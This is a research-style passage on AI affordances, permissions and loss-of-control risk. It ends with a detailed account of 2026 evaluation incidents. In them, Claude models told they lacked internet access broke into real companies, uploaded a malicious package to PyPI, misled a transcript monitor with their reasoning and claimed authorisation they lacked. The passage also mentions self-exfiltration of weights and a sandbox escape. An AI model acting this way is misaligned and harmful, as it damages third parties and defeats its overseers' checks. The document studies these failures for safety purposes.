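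Their best example is a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal through which it exchanges messages with researchers. Its contextual capabilities are small, but if it is persuasive enough, it may talk the researchers into giving it internet access, and its reachable capabilities are then dangerously large. In the notation above, the set of settings it can reach, $R(S_0, A)$, depends on its abilities $A$ as well as its starting setting $S_0$. An auditor who looked only at the terminal would approve the system. Finding out whether the terminal is enough of a barrier requires a model audit that tests how persuasive the system is.

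Stix and colleagues identify a commercial reason for the same correlation. They expect affordances to widen, even if people are careful at first, because companies gain more from giving systems broad access as those systems become more capable.

The line between absolute capabilities and affordances is also unclear in places. Sharkey and colleagues say that adding information about hacking to a system's prompt or database may change its absolute capabilities, whereas access to the same information on a website is an affordance. They also say that scaffolding programs influence affordances while the prompts inside those programs shape capabilities. But a developer may well install both together. Whether a change counts as one to capabilities or to affordances therefore depends partly on where the analyst draws the system's boundary.

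Some laboratory evidence suggests that systems can obtain new affordances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on tasks relevant to autonomous replication. The models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their performance on the other tasks was less consistent. In at least one other laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. These results are a poor guide to which affordances current systems could obtain, because the settings were artificial and newer models are much more capable.

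### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues concentrate on factors outside the model because experts disagree about which capabilities matter for loss of control, which they think makes capability thresholds unusable for now. To show this disagreement, they compare two documents that many experts helped to write. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included scheming, offensive hacking and theory of mind among the relevant capabilities. The European code of practice had a different list, with several items that Stix and colleagues regard as behaviours rather than capabilities, such as resistance to having one's goals changed. Views of what a capability consists of also change. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind grouped deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, with other deception and persuasion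 risks. A year later they treated it as a separate area with its own subcategories. Several companies have set danger thresholds for related capabilities, but these do not refer to loss of control.

These disagreements make precise thresholds hard to defend, but a company could still use a rough one with a wide margin for error, alongside the procedure that Stix and colleagues propose.

The first of their procedure's three components is the deployment context, meaning what the system is for and where it operates. A team decides whether the context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction would do severe damage and could set off further failures before anyone had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. The team then works out how a failure could spread to connected systems. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they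 advise refusing deployment whatever the benefits.

The second component is the affordance review described earlier, in which the team considers every action that each affordance could enable. The third is permissions, which the team keeps to the minimum that the task needs, weighing the benefit of each against the loss of human oversight. For example, an agent that may run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing. For both components, the team has to allow for the possibility that a future system will manipulate people into giving it more affordances or permissions. The team is also advised to repeat the whole exercise at regular intervals and whenever the risk changes.

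Stix and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises and answers a user's email. They assume that the inbox is not high-stakes and go through the proposed affordances and permissions:

| Proposed affordance or permission | Concern | Narrower version |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Replying to email does not require it | Remove it |
| Deleting emails | The user may be unable to recover them | Allow archiving only |
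| Access to the user's files | The assistant could attach a confidential file | One folder that only the user can fill, or user approval before sending |
| Reading emails | It could pass on the contents of other messages | Show it only the current thread |
| Reading the calendar | It could reveal private appointments | Show only free and busy times |
| Downloading attachments | It could download malware | Block downloads, or allow only small files of safer types |

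A team could make most of the changes in an afternoon. But the table is far from a complete list of actions, which would be hard to write for even one of these tools. Stix and colleagues say that the example is not exhaustive, and they leave out attackers who take over the assistant by hiding instructions in an incoming email. Removing internet access isolates the assistant less than it seems to, because the assistant can still email anyone with an address and ask them to look something up.

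The procedure still depends partly on the model's properties. One item on its checklist is which behaviours an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and another is whether the system can manipulate users into granting more access. A team that knows nothing about the model cannot answer either question, although it can assume the worst.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the procedure will be enough in the long run. They predict that society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control, or could gain that access by itself. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger the loss of control. Since nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never occur, they speculate that most paths from this state end in loss of control.

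That conclusion needs more than the lack of a guarantee. If $p_t$ is the chance of a disaster in year $t$, given that none has happened before, the chance of getting through $n$ years safely is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - p_t)$$

If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of avoiding a disaster falls to about 37% after a century and eventually approaches zero. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening stays below 2%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the systems become dangerous. Stix and colleagues suggest that layers of safeguards might hold off the disaster indefinitely, though they expect that to be difficult.

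### Treating an affordance as a resource

Both Apollo frameworks use "affordance" to mean something that people can give to a system or take away, whereas relational accounts use it to mean a possible action, which depends on who is acting. The Apollo usage has practical advantages. An email account, for example, appears in a system's settings, and the person responsible for it can switch it off. Two analysts who read the same settings should list the same affordances, so the method is likely to do well on agreement. A regulator can also write a rule about internet access more easily than a rule about everything that internet access makes possible.

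The disadvantage of listing affordances is that the list stays the same when a company replaces its model with a more capable one, even though the new model can do more with the same tools. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes such model swaps among the ways safety margins can erode without any component failing.

A list of resources also encourages people to review them one at a time. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a graph to explain the problem. An arrow from $u$ to $v$ means that having $u$ alone is enough to obtain $v$, so an arrow can't show that $v$ requires both $u_1$ and $u_2$. The leak that requires both file access and an email account has this form, so a reviewer who checks each separately may approve both. The email assistant above has eight proposed affordances and permissions, which make 28 pairs and 255 combinations of any size.

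*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* gives another reason not to list tools. Several competing services let an agent search the web, and separate controls for each would soon be out of date. The capabilities it lists instead are roughly what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. An analyst can combine the two approaches by starting with the resources, which are easy to find, and then working out what actions they allow the particular model to take.

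Readers of the European code of practice interpret its term "model affordances" in two ways. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* treats affordances as resources, giving access to tools as an example. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) say that affordances arise from the interaction between a model, its interface and its users, so a chat window might make it possible to produce deceptive content. A company could comply with the first interpretation by listing the model's tools, but the second would require it to study its users.

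Analysing affordances works better for direct harms than for indirect ones. If a criminal uses a coding agent to break into a network, an analyst can trace the damage to particular actions and the tools that allowed them. When AI contributes to unemployment or an arms race, it is unclear which actions by which systems are responsible. Economic policy or a treaty may be a better remedy in these cases than restricting the tools AI systems can use.

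One of the disaster scenarios collected by Stix and colleagues shows how an indirect harm could get past their own checklist. In this scenario, taken from earlier work by Critch and Russell, a popular email assistant gradually makes people more distrustful and more anxious about writing to one another. Every message could be one that the assistant had permission to send, and it takes years for everyone to notice the pattern. Stix and colleagues assume that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults, or 2.74 million people, and put the medical cost at about $6.3 billion a year.

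### Uptake in policy and research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a system's environment that affect the risk of losing control: the importance of the systems it interacts with, its access and its permissions. These resemble the three components of the Apollo procedure. The report treats rules on access and permissions as a choice for policymakers, and warns that companies under competitive pressure may cut back on such limits when they are costly.

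The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. However, the code's safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems. The company that trains a model often has no say in which mailbox or files a customer later connects to it, so someone else controls some of the most important affordances.

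The tests developers commonly use are of little help here. Prandi and colleagues compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code's lists of capabilities and propensities. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. They did not include affordances in the comparison, and written questions without tools could hardly have tested them.

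Researchers who work on agents that operate computers have also begun to treat deployment as a separate source of risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes it a distinct stage because this is when a model first gets real tools, permissions and users. One factor the paper adds is whether the agent's memory ends with each task or carries over to other tasks and users. It also argues that the configuration can account for a large share of an agent's risk, but it bases this on public descriptions of one assistant, OpenClaw, and does not measure the share. To measure it, researchers would have to run one model in many configurations and many models in one configuration, and compare how much the rate of harm varied in each case.

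## Actual, perceived, hidden and false affordances

An inventory of an AI system's tools and permissions shows which actions are possible, but not which ones its users believe are possible or the model treats as possible. Both users and models can overlook possible actions or mistake impossible ones for possible. Design researchers have argued about how to distinguish actual from perceived possibilities since the late 1980s, when Donald Norman popularized the term "affordance" among designers in a sense that mixed the two.

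### How designers changed the word

James Gibson held that affordances exist even when nobody notices them, and he attributed mistakes about them to the information that reaches the observer. In the "visual cliff" experiment of 1960, Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk extended a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop. The glass afforded support but looked like empty air, and many crawling infants patted it and would not cross. Adults make the opposite mistake when they take a closed glass door for an open doorway and walk into it.

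In *The Psychology of Everyday Things* (1988), Norman argued that people can cope with thousands of objects they may meet only once because an object's appearance gives clues to its use. He used the word affordance for "the perceived and actual properties of the thing", and added in an endnote that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of what they see. In *Affordances*, McGrenere and Ho (2000) illustrate how this differs from Gibson's sense of the word with a door that has no handle and no flat panel. The door affords opening in Gibson's sense to anyone able to push it, but not in Norman's original sense, because nothing shows which way it opens.

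In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) later took the blame for the confusion, explaining that he had meant perceived affordances all along. He had seen designers in an online discussion say that they had "put an affordance" on a screen when they had only drawn something there. A user with a mouse can already click on every pixel, so drawing a button adds no new action and only shows where a click will be useful. Norman concluded that designers can change what is possible and what seems possible independently of each other.

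In "Signifiers, not affordances", a 2008 column in *Interactions* magazine, Norman proposed the word "signifier" for any perceivable cue that people can interpret, including accidental ones. For example, an empty railway platform suggests to a late passenger that the train has gone. He told designers to forget affordances and provide signifiers. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2013) kept both words, saying that affordances determine which actions are possible and signifiers communicate where to perform them. He also defined an affordance as a relationship between an object's properties and an agent's capabilities, which is close to Gibson's view.

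By then the word had several meanings. McGrenere and Ho reviewed 19 papers, mostly from the main conference on human-computer interaction, and found that eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman's original usage and five fitted neither. They recommended returning to Gibson's definition, but adding that an affordance can be easier or harder to act on. This puts the ease of an action on a separate scale from how clearly it is signalled. For example, a typed command can be quicker than a menu for an expert who has memorised it, even though nothing on the screen shows a beginner that the command exists.

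McGrenere and Ho also disagreed with Norman about software. Norman had treated the scroll bar as a learned convention, not an affordance. They replied that scrolling is an affordance built into the program and only the bar's appearance is a convention. An analyst of AI agents needs this broader usage, because almost everything an agent does is a call to a software function. Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) doubt that returning to Gibson would help, because his concept describes animals in their environments and, in their view, has limited relevance to computing. But for predicting harm, Gibson's concept has the advantage of including dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

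### Hess's objection to Norman

Hess's master's thesis, *Tracing the Origins and Usage of Affordances in Human-Computer Interaction* (2015), argues that Norman's definition weakens the concept. In Norman's account, a familiar feature such as a door handle calls up a learned model of how such things work, so a designer who knows the model can predict what people will do. Hess objects that the psychology of affordances never supported such predictions. The psychologist James Cutting had listed what a sheet of paper affords, including writing sonnets, making paper aeroplanes and cleaning up after a dog, and concluded that his behaviour was "virtually unconstrained" by it. Later psychologists accept that affordances can invite behaviour, but hold that people can always ignore the invitation. According to Hess, designers who use Norman's definition and the psychological one interchangeably therefore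 claim scientific support for predictions that only Norman's allows.

Hess is right that nobody can deduce behaviour from a signal alone. But researchers can observe whether people respond to a particular signal, and Norman asked designers to do that. Hess welcomes the rejection of perceived affordances because it frees designers from the need for empirical proof, but a safety team could hardly do without such proof.

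Norman's advice about evidence also has limits when the concern is misuse. He cites Jakob Nielsen's view that watching three to five people is enough for most purposes. If one user in three misreads a button, a designer who watches five users has an 87% chance of seeing the mistake, but if one user in a thousand would try something harmful, the chance of seeing it is about 0.5%.

### Gaver's table

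*Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) separated affordances from the information about them eight years before Norman's apology. Its table classifies cases by whether an action is possible and whether perceptible information suggests that it is. A vertical door handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked, and a pit hidden by brush affords falling although nothing shows it. The table below illustrates Gaver's four categories with invented AI examples.

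| Gaver's term | Possible? | Signalled? | A person using a chatbot | An AI agent using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptible affordance | Yes | Yes | A button on the page lets the person upload a file | The agent's instructions list a calendar tool, and it works |
| Hidden affordance | Yes | No | The chatbot can read photographs of handwriting, but the page doesn't mention it | A settings file that the agent can open contains the password to a customer database |
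| False affordance | No | Yes | The chatbot offers to send a reminder tomorrow but has no means of doing so | The instructions still list an email tool that the company has disconnected |
| Correct rejection | No | No | The chatbot cannot pay the person's rent, and nothing suggests that it can | The agent has no route to the payroll system and no hint of one |

McGrenere and Ho dislike the term "false affordance" because the information is false, rather than the affordance itself. This distinction is useful for finding a fix. In the example of the disconnected email tool, the company can fix the problem by correcting the agent's instructions.

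People sometimes miss an action that is signalled, as when they overlook a button, and Gaver notes that they can also infer a hidden affordance from other evidence. A language model has a great deal of such evidence, since its training text includes software manuals and code. It may guess that a certain kind of computer has a particular program installed, even if its instructions never mention the program. An analyst may therefore be wrong to assume that an agent will use only the tools in its instructions.

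Gaver's table also groups cases where there is no information about an action with cases where the information suggests the action is impossible, because in both cases nothing suggests that it is possible. Norman once saw a row of vertical pipes that seemed to block a service road in a public park, until a park vehicle drove straight through them. The pipes were made of rubber, so they let staff through but kept ordinary drivers out only as long as those drivers believed the pipes were rigid. An instruction that denies an AI agent internet access works the same way if the connection is live, as it was in several incidents in 2026. Hiding an action makes an attempt less likely but doesn't stop it from succeeding. Norman still approves of some concealment, and his essay *Affordances and Design* mentions "back doors" for maintenance staff that ordinary users had better not know about.

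Exploration can reveal hidden affordances. Gaver describes a door handle that looks graspable but gives no visible sign that it turns. A person who grasps it and happens to press down feels it turn, and then naturally pulls. He calls these "sequential affordances", because acting on one reveals the next. Similarly, an AI agent might list the contents of a folder, notice a settings file, open it and find the database password. What the agent perceives as possible at the start of a task can therefore differ greatly from what it perceives ten steps later.

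### Imagined affordances

Some communication scholars use the term "imagined affordances" for expectations, including mistaken ones, that shape how people use a technology. These include users' hopes and fears as well as designers' assumptions about users. For example, more than half of the Facebook users whom Eslami and colleagues studied in 2015 did not know that an algorithm chose which posts appeared in their news feed. After seeing their friends' posts unfiltered, many of these users blamed themselves for having missed important ones.

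Similar expectations could cause harm with chatbots. Suppose a nurse believes a chatbot checks every answer against a medical database, and so copies a wrong dose from the chatbot. The chatbot cannot perform this check, so a list of its actual affordances would not include it. The analyst would have to ask the nurse to find out about the expectation.

The term was meant to include what users imagine in the definition of an affordance. This would make the definition less useful for prediction, because an analyst could no longer say that the nurse was wrong about what the chatbot affords. It is better to record users' expectations separately, next to what the system can actually do.

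### What each kind of list predicts

Actual affordances set the limits of what can happen, while perceived ones affect what people or AI agents will try, and when. For a deliberate action $a$, the probability that an agent carries it out can be written as

$$P(a) = P(\text{believes}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{believes}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

where "believes" means that the agent takes $a$ to be possible. The last factor is zero unless $a$ is an actual affordance. The middle one depends on the agent's motives or, for an AI model, its propensities.

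Suppose employees could leak a document from a company's chatbot in two equally effective ways, through a "share" button or through an obscure trick with web addresses. If half the employees know about the button, one in 10,000 knows the trick, and those who know each method are equally inclined to use it, then a leak through the button is 5,000 times as likely. A list of actual affordances would include both methods but give no basis for ranking them. On the four tests set out at the start, it would do well on coverage and badly on discrimination.

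A list of perceived affordances has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out whatever people have yet to discover. Suppose each user of a system independently has a one-in-a-million chance per day of discovering a particular harmful use. With 1,000 users, there is about a 31% chance that at least one finds it within a year. With a million users, there is about a 63% chance on the first day. Widely used chatbots have far more users than that, so people may discover a use almost immediately after a public release, even if it looked too obscure to worry about in a small trial.

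Discoveries also spread from person to person. Norman has a photograph of a flat-topped wall around a stairwell at KAIST, a university in Korea. Once one person has left an empty drink container on the wall, he explains, others who see it take it as a sign that they may do the same. A user who posts a trick for getting round a chatbot's refusals has a similar effect on readers. The number of people who know about the action may rise from almost none to many within days, although neither the model nor its tools have changed. An analyst who surveyed users before the post would have missed the action.

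An analyst's list of actual affordances may be incomplete, because it includes only those the analyst perceives. In *Affordances and Design*, Norman suspects that nobody knows all the affordances of even everyday objects, and he adds that some are dangerous. The analyst's advantage over users is being able to search deliberately, with access to source code and settings that most users never see.

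The formula does not cover accidents. A person can fall into a covered pit without knowing it is there. Someone who walks into a glass door is trying to pass through it, which is impossible, and has not perceived that they could collide with it. An AI agent could make the same sort of mistake with files. If its instructions list a backup tool that no longer works, the agent may try to back up a folder and then delete the originals. The false affordance of backing up the folder leads the agent to act on a real one, deleting the files. A list of hazards should therefore include false affordances, even though the agent can never succeed in acting on them.

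### The model as a second perceiver

Norman's 2013 definition allows the agent to be a machine as well as a person or an animal. Unlike a hammer, an AI model has its own beliefs about what it can do, at least in the sense that it answers and acts as if it could do some things and not others. It can base these beliefs on its instructions, its training text and the results of its earlier actions, any of which can mislead it. For instance, the training text may describe an older version of the product that had no web browser.

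What a model writes can change what users believe it can do. A user may miss an appointment after relying on a chatbot's offer to send a reminder it cannot send. If a chatbot wrongly says it cannot open spreadsheets, the user may give up, leaving a working tool hidden. A fraudster who sees nothing useful on a chatbot's page can ask the model what its tools could do, and a helpful answer can reveal uses the page did not show. Analysts of misuse therefore need to consider both what a person believes and what the model might tell them.

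In cases of misalignment, the user may never have thought of the harmful action. The risk then depends on which actions the model identifies as possible and whether its supervisors have thought of them too, because people seldom guard against actions they believe are impossible. An agent that finds a database password is more dangerous if the security team believes the agent cannot access the database.

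A company can influence an agent's perceived and actual affordances separately. Editing the agent's instructions changes what it perceives as possible, while disconnecting a tool changes what is possible. Editing is often quicker, but the agent may find out whether an action is possible by trying it, as a person does with Gaver's door handle.

### How well models perceive affordances

Early results were poor. *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) introduced A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures of objects and places for models that can process images as well as text. One question shows a compass, without naming it, and asks which of five statements describe what it can be used for. The model is not told how many are correct. The headline score counts only exact matches, so a model that finds two of three correct statements gets no credit. Five options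 allow 31 possible combinations of one or more answers, which makes guessing difficult.

The best of 17 models, Gemini-2.0-Pro, scored 18.05%. People scored between 81.25% and 85.34%, and random guessing scored 5.55%. The gap is partly due to annotators and models revising the questions in turn until a model failed to answer correctly, which selected for questions that models of the time found hard.

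One group of questions covers objects with a misleading appearance, such as a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant. Models scored between 46% and 70%, compared with 45% for guessing and at least 84% for people. Claude-3.7-Sonnet had the second-highest overall score but was barely above chance on these questions. Another group covers affordances that differ between individuals, such as a pushchair that provides a seat for an infant but not for an adult. The best model scored 12.32%, while the lowest human score was 76.03%. On this test, models were especially weak at judging for whom an action is possible, which is the core of Gibson's concept.

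These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced the models several times. *Robobench* (2025), a test of models intended to act as a robot's "brain", now includes newer models. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 85.70 on its affordance questions, only modestly different from the human reference, although most of the other 17 models were uneven or weak. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the difference between 18 and 86 does not measure how much models have improved. Still, the higher score means that A4Bench is no longer good evidence that models are bad at perceiving affordances.

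Both tests deal with physical objects and scenes, whereas most of the harms discussed so far would involve software. A model could recognise that a pushchair is too small for an adult and still be wrong about whether its own email tool works. To test that, evaluators could build a setting with, say, 50 actions that an agent can perform and 50 that it cannot, and ask the agent to sort them before it starts work. If it classes 30 of the possible actions and 5 of the impossible ones as possible, it has recognised 60% of its actual affordances and mistaken 10% of the impossible actions for possible ones. Evaluators could ask again after an hour of work to see how many hidden affordances it had discovered.

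## When AI models were told they had no internet access and did

In several tests in 2026, the AI company Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access when they did, and the models broke into the computers of real organisations. The cases show how much an agent's actual affordances, perceived affordances and permissions can differ. They are well documented because Anthropic later replayed parts of the tests with small changes and with different models.

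### The July disclosure

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a Claude model had gone online and gained unauthorised access to live systems. Each incident affected a different organisation. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

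All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill in which the model has to break into a made-up network and retrieve a hidden secret, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where to look for the flag. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing. Anthropic had also turned off the filters that block hacking in its public products, as testers usually do to measure a model's full ability.

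The models responded differently to signs that they had reached real systems. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, had trouble with its fictional target and came across a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the company's systems were real, but that never led it to stop. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

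Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded again that its surroundings were simulated, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year as 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and one of them gave Mythos 5 a way into a security company's live database.

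The third model, an internal research prototype, could not reach its target and broke into an unrelated company's systems while looking for it. Late in the run, it concluded that the company was real, and it stopped. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped, but warned that three uncontrolled cases could not establish a trend.

### From operational failure to misalignment

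In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). Anthropic had given the models false information, and it thought the models were arguably reasonable to treat whatever they found as part of the simulation.

A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic still blamed a failure of operational security but added two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

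On 9 September, Anthropic followed up with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which it accepted that Claude's writing did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task with the command meant for that, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

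The September diagnosis rests mostly on replays. Researchers stop a transcript at a chosen point, change something or ask the model a question, and let it continue many times. In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the events leading up to it. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research prototype, which had spent longer on the question. It labelled 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

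The false statement in the prompt does excuse some of this. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the prompt is true, in which case any internet it finds must be a replica. It then comes across five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely on the real internet as on a replica. The odds that the internet is real are now

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 3^5 \approx 2.5$$

or a probability of about 71%. A model that trusts its prompt could therefore be wrong for a while and still be reasoning well. But Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and continued for roughly 1,850 more.

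Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge a possible effect on the real world as it got closer to uploading the package. When researchers paused the transcript soon after it had settled on the upload, it acknowledged such an effect in up to 88% of its answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero around the upload itself, at about action 1,400. Mythos 5 acknowledged harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described their question as a private note that the test's operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

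Other replays changed one thing at a time, to find out what would have stopped each model:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the upload | It wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package |
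| Research prototype | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the target was real | It backed off in every replay, compared with 5.5% when nothing was changed |
| Research prototype | Permission to end the task if the environment had failed | It gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted on the real site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% |
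| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It acted on the site in about 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | It left the site alone in every replay |

Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. When answering follow-up questions, it identified the company as real 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it was authorised to be there. It usually explained that the organisers must have arranged for a real company to take part. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that nobody had. The mistake about permission explains why more proof that the company was real made no difference.

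Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain by a mistaken belief. Strong hints that the internet was real changed what it wrote far more than what it did, which suggests that its talk of a simulation was partly an excuse. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the tools' output suggested that the model also represented the environment as real. These tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

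Mythos 5's written reasoning was persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that checks transcripts afterwards for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcripts included the reasoning, and about half when the researchers removed it.

The prototype's decision to stop may have been lucky. In replays from the point where it had originally stopped, it did so again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance, it would have had about a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if a model that has continued once tends to continue again, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

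Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. AI graders did most of the sorting, and the company has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. In September it signed an agreement giving the evaluation group METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) is separate from that investigation. It relied only on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

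### Instructions instead of claims

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to phrase limits in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". It also asked them to list the targets and actions that are in scope.

Anthropic's statement that the models had no internet access described what was possible, so it could restrain them only as long as they believed it. Once a model had loaded a web page, it could conclude that the statement was false, which left it without guidance on what to do next. Or it could keep believing the statement and infer that the page was a simulation, which would make attacking it seem harmless. Finding a live connection gives a model no reason to doubt an instruction about what is allowed,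 just as a "No entry" sign still applies when the door is unlocked.

A tester therefore has to settle three facts separately: whether an action is possible, whether the agent believes it is possible, and whether the agent has permission to take it. In these tests, the models could reach the internet but were told in the prompt that they could not, and nobody had said whether they were allowed to use it.

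The incidents also involved beliefs about what an action would affect. Mythos 5 knew that it could upload a package, but it wrote as if it were uploading to a simulated copy of PyPI when it was uploading to the real registry. In the terms of Gaver's table, the real registry was a hidden affordance and the simulated one was a false affordance. An analyst who records only that an agent "can publish software" leaves out the mistaken belief about what the upload would affect, which made this incident harmful.

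The replays give the new rule some support, since a prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 completely. They also show that an instruction can quickly lose its effect. Researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped in 90% of replays. This fell to 55% after one turn of its own activity and 40% after three. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a sentence at the top of the prompt might have little effect by the end. However, the model was already well into an attack when it received this reminder, and the same words at the start might have prevented the attack.

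A later set of simulated exercises is less reassuring. Each could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of theirs. These rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the AI system running the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that said its surroundings were simulated was right. Still, stating the scope clearly did not prevent the harmful actions.

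Besides wording, Anthropic's practices for outside testers make isolation from the internet the default and require a configuration check before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision and with orders to stop and report if it finds one. They should confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for one outside it.

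### What an analysis of the setting could have caught

The judgements below name precautions that would have prevented an incident, which is easy to do in hindsight, so they are not evidence that affordance analysis can predict incidents. They can still separate facts about the setting that someone could have checked from facts about the model that nobody could have inferred from the setting.

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. An analysis of affordances could have found the fault, but only if the analyst had examined the running machines. An analyst working from the prompt would have recorded "no internet access". A second analyst would have done the same, so their agreement would not have revealed the error. Testing only the machine on which the agent started would not have been enough either. Mythos 5 went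 online with credentials that it found during the exercise, and the prototype went through the machines it was attacking. The analyst would have had to check everything the agent could reach, directly or indirectly.

The analyst should also have looked for missing harmless actions. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop, but its only command for doing so was broken, and the prototype gave up readily once researchers allowed it to. Analysts reviewing affordances normally look for dangerous actions to remove, but here adding a working way to quit would probably have prevented some of the harm.

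The setting cannot explain why some models went on and others did not. To test this, Anthropic placed each of nine models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and recorded whether it took the next step. Mythos 5 refrained in only about 23% of replays, whereas Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refrained in all of them. But at the point where the prototype had begun to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never refrained, while Mythos 5 refrained in about 38% of replays. Each replay covered a single turn that followed another model's actions, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a model would do by itself. Still, a single score for recklessness would probably have predicted behaviour badly, because the order of the models changed with the situation.

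Training may partly explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic made two versions of the model and trained only one on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. It released the other version because employees found it more usable. The company now says that leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. An inventory of tools and connections would not have shown that the tasks were left out, but Anthropic's own audits before release also gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

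OpenAI's case in July was harder to anticipate by analysing the setting, because there was no open connection to find. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave a sealed environment, then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's, explains that the model was trying to get the solutions to the test it was taking.

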